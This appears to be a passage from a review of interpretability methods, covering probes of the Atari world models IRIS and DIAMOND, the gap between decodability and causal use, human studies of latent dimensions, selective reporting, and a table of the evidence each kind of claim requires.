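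The evidence on encoders that feed a world model, a network that predicts what an environment will do next, comes from probes. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tested two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each 64 by 64 frame into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next ones with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model. Zhang recorded the activations of every layer for 10,000 frames per game and read the true positions and scores from the emulated console's memory. Zhang then trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict each of these variables from the activations, and computed R² on held-out frames.

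The table shows the linear R² in Breakout for the best layer of each model, and for a probe on the raw pixels:

| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect values for the paddle and the score are weak evidence of what the models learned, because a linear probe can recover both directly from the pixels. The ball's horizontal position was fairly easy to recover from the models, but linear probes explained less than 60% of the variance in its vertical position. The neural-network probe raised the horizontal R² to 0.91 for both models, but the vertical R² only to 0.59 for IRIS and 0.63 for DIAMOND. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the linear R² for the ball was 0.97 for IRIS and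 0.98 for DIAMOND.

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. R² was about −0.5 with shuffled labels, which the inputs can't predict, so the probes were overfitting. Overfitting is easy on raw pixels with 10,000 frames, because each 64 by 64 frame has at least 4,096 pixel values. The negative R² for raw pixels may therefore make the models' improvement over their input look larger than it was.

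The results support the claim that the two models' activations encode the ball's position roughly linearly. Like other probe results, they don't show whether any single dimension tracks the ball.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Probes are often criticized for showing that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, gives three ways a probe can mislead. It can detect a property that merely correlates with the one of interest, it can find information that later layers may never use, and it can fit noise if it is too flexible.

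Zhang tried to answer the objection by intervening on the sixth of IRIS's ten transformer layers in Breakout. The intervention shifts the activations by α·ŵ, where ŵ is the unit vector in the direction that the linear probe found. Zhang measured the resulting change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which correlated with the size of the shift at about 0.97 for both ball coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

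That correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. KL divergence is zero when there is no shift and can't be negative, so for small shifts it grows with the square of α along almost any direction. If α takes evenly spaced values starting from zero, α and α² correlate at 0.97. A random direction should therefore give about the same correlation, unless it has no effect on the model's output.

The size of the effect is more informative. At α = 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle's direction and 0.002 for the ball's. But Zhang reports no comparison with random directions of the same length, so we can't tell whether 0.002 is more than any shift of that length would cause. A more direct test would be to shift the activations along the ball's direction and check whether the ball moves in the predicted frame.

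Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found cases where a network contains information that it doesn't use. They trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in an image with 100% accuracy. They then copied the activations of single tokens from one image's run into another's to see whether the predicted count changed. In the middle layers, copying one object's token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the prediction from 1 to 2. In the final layers, copying a token that covered an object no longer changed the prediction, even though a linear probe on that token could read the total count with over 90% accuracy, which was higher than in the middle layers.

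Part of this mismatch follows from the architecture. If a transformer classifies images from a separate summary token, nothing left in the other tokens after the last attention step can affect the answer. The result in the middle layers is more surprising, and it means the network may use a token even if probing that token gives a poor result.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a language model. It split a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder entries, then counted how often the model's answer flipped when some of them were removed. Removing entries that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of entries that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's direction therefore included entries that the model mostly didn't use, along with some that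 it did.

For world models there is a further gap between containing the current state and predicting how it will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if its latent vector determines the true state and its latent predictions match what the encoder outputs once the real events have happened. They measure the match after H steps with an R²:

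LRC(H) = R²(latent vector encoded at step H, latent vector predicted H steps ahead).

In a constructed example, they gave a controller the exact state of a simulated cart and pole but added noise to its predictions. Probes still had an R² of 1, but LRC and the controller's reward both fell. They then tested three kinds of trained world model, including the LeWorldModel of Maes and colleagues, on three simple control tasks. None was faithful, and models trained on camera images did especially poorly on velocities. Some agents still earned high rewards because their other parts compensated for the model's inaccurate predictions. A high probe score for an object's current position is therefore not evidence that the model has learned how the object moves.

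### Whether people understand dimensions that score well

Disentanglement scores compare latent dimensions with a list of factors, without involving people. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people better understand models with higher scores. Participants adjusted a slider for each latent dimension to make a decoder's image match a target image, and the decoder's image changed immediately as they moved a slider. They could skip an unsolved question after 30 seconds, or 45 seconds for handwritten digits.

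The experiments used dSprites, MNIST and a data set called Sinelines, in which each example is a curve made by adding a sine wave to a straight line. For dSprites and Sinelines, Ross and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a decoder that takes the true factors as its inputs. All had five dimensions. Fifteen online workers per data set did the slider task with all three models:

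| Data set | Model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | true factors | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Sinelines | autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | true factors | 1 | 1 | 83% |

Participants did better with the models that had higher scores. This is good evidence for a link, but there were only three models per data set, and they differed in more than disentanglement. Even with perfectly disentangled dimensions, participants failed to solve about a fifth of the questions. In interviews with three students, one worked out that two sliders of the dSprites VAE moved the shape "in the diagonal way" and found this confusing. The two dimensions they controlled mixed horizontal and vertical position, much as encoder B mixes two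 brightnesses.

MNIST has no true factors, so Ross and colleagues had 105 more workers test models trained with different methods. With five dimensions, participants solved 38% of the questions with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 62% with the TC-VAE and 73% with a TC-VAE that was also given digit labels. The labels let people choose the digit directly, which probably explains much of that version's lead. The analysis excluded anyone who solved no questions. With ten dimensions, this removed 58% of the people who tried the autoencoder and 12% of those who tried the version with labels, so the real difference is probably larger.

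Ten more students, five of them working with the five-dimensional models, tried to name the MNIST dimensions. Few could name any dimension of the autoencoder. Their names for one TC-VAE dimension were "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". The students agreed more closely on names for the version with digit labels, where most described one dimension as some kind of rotation or skew.

Correctly reading a traversal printed in a paper is poor evidence that someone understands the dimension. In a simpler task, sixty workers saw an image and judged one hidden dimension at a time as low, medium or high, with the help of traversals or example images. This task didn't reliably separate the models. On Sinelines with example images, people were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. The interviews suggest that participants matched pictures without working out what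 the dimension meant. Some true factors were also hard to judge this way, because a sine wave looks the same at the lowest and highest values of its phase.

### Human studies of newer encoders

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, compared six vision transformers, two trained on labelled images and four general-purpose models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each and tested whether people could understand its individual entries. For each entry, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly, with heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the entry to be active in a new image or described the entry in words. The analysis covers 377 participants.

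On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, the larger model trained with labels scored 86 and the general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80. Models whose entries had more concentrated heatmaps did better on both tasks. Concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with clicking accuracy, 0.99 with how well the descriptions fitted the images, and 0.82 with how closely people's descriptions agreed.

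This makes diffuse maps somewhat relevant to whether people can name a dimension, without assuming anything about mixing. But the correlations compare only six models, and don't show that diffuse entries are harder than compact ones within a model. Participants also saw the heatmaps, so a diffuse one gave them less help. People might do better with a traversal, which can reveal a global factor such as lighting.

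Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the lowest agreement between descriptions. So an author's feeling that a dimension is clear is weak evidence that it is interpretable.

Chance level also needs checking. Earlier studies asked people to choose which of two images activates a unit, so guessing should be correct 50% of the time. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. They could apparently rule out the wrong image without knowing what the unit responds to.

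Other recent studies found moderate success. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people matched visual concepts learned by a model to one of four regions in a new image. They were right 69% of the time with the best method and 52% with the worst, while guessing would give at most 25%. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), 432 people judged whether each of 1,059 dimensions reflected an object's meaning, its visual appearance, both or neither. Judgements were least reliable for dimensions that most people labelled "both", so people disagree even about the general type of some dimensions.

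Automatic scores can't yet replace these tests. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) computed several interpretability scores for 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder, image encoder and data set. One was the monosemanticity score, which had agreed well with people in an earlier test. For another, a language model described an entry and then predicted where it would be active. Neither score correlated strongly with the other or with the standard measures. The researchers also checked the language-model score against 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62, but with only two entries and 14 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

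Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* that more disentangled recommendation models are more interpretable. Their interpretability score is high when classifiers for different factors rely on different latent dimensions. It uses the same classifiers as their disentanglement score and measures something similar, so the correlation is unsurprising and doesn't show whether people can interpret the dimensions. Their attempt to reproduce published disentanglement scores is more informative. They obtained 0.188 for a β-VAE on film ratings, where an earlier paper had reported 0.745.

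### Selective display

Papers often show only a few dimensions, and readers can't tell whether the rest look similar. The choice of which trained model to show matters just as much. Suppose training leaves a and b rotated by a random angle, so that each run has a 22% chance of landing within 10° of the true axes. An author who trains ten encoders and picks the clearest has a 92% chance of showing nearly pure dimensions, even though the method does nothing to align them.

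Readers will rarely be able to detect selective reporting. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied a different kind of explanation, one that describes how an input would have to change to get a different output. Results varied more between random seeds than between honest and selected reports, so the selected reports looked ordinary. Publishing the seed doesn't help if the author tried several and mentions only one.

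Showing a clear example is reasonable if the author says how they chose it. *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users* (2025) interprets one dimension (number 33) of a user model and adds that this doesn't make the dimension unique, because training determines the latent space only up to rotation and rescaling. Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately showed the models with the most distinct maps. Even these were hard to read, so the selection strengthened their negative result, though it would have weakened a positive one.

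It is better to report how many dimensions were tested. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sampled 150 entries from a model that predicts molecular structures and scored the 141 that passed a basic filter. The test was to spot the one example in five that didn't belong. By a standard significance test, 61 of the 141 entries scored above chance, compared with about seven expected by luck. The paper itself uses a stricter threshold, and it discloses that its main panel was drawn from a range of entries already known to show the effect.

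### What to show for each claim

The evidence an author needs depends on how much they claim:

| Claim | What the author needs to show |
|---|---|
| The factor is decodable | A probe predicts it on new images, and does better than probes on raw pixels, on an untrained encoder and with shuffled labels. |
| The model uses it | Shifting the latent vector along the probe's direction changes the output as the factor itself would. Random shifts of the same length don't. |
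| A direction or subspace encodes it | Changing the factor moves the vector along that direction or within that subspace. Changing any other known factor leaves that part of the vector the same. |
| One dimension encodes it alone | The dimension changes with this factor and stays the same when each other known factor changes. |
| The dimensions are disentangled | The same holds for every active dimension, in a full table of dimensions and factors, for several random seeds. |
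| People can name a dimension | People who haven't seen the author's label give similar descriptions, and can use them to predict the dimension's value for new images. |
| Each dimension has a nameable meaning | All active dimensions pass the naming test, and the author reports any that fail. |

The claim that a system uses a factor cannot be tested on an encoder alone. Testing it requires a component that could use the factor, such as a decoder, a predictor or a controller.

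None of these claims requires an attribution map. A map can suggest which factor to vary first or that a dimension depends on an irrelevant part of the image, but an intervention is still needed to confirm what the map suggests. If the factors can't be varied separately, as with most collections of photographs, an author can show that a factor is decodable and that people agree on a name for the dimension, but can't rule out that the dimension also depends on something nobody labelled.

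The last claim is hard to satisfy because it applies to each dimension. If every dimension had an independent 90% chance of passing the naming test, all ten dimensions of a small VAE would pass only 35% of the time. Most papers could make a better-supported claim by reporting how many dimensions passed.
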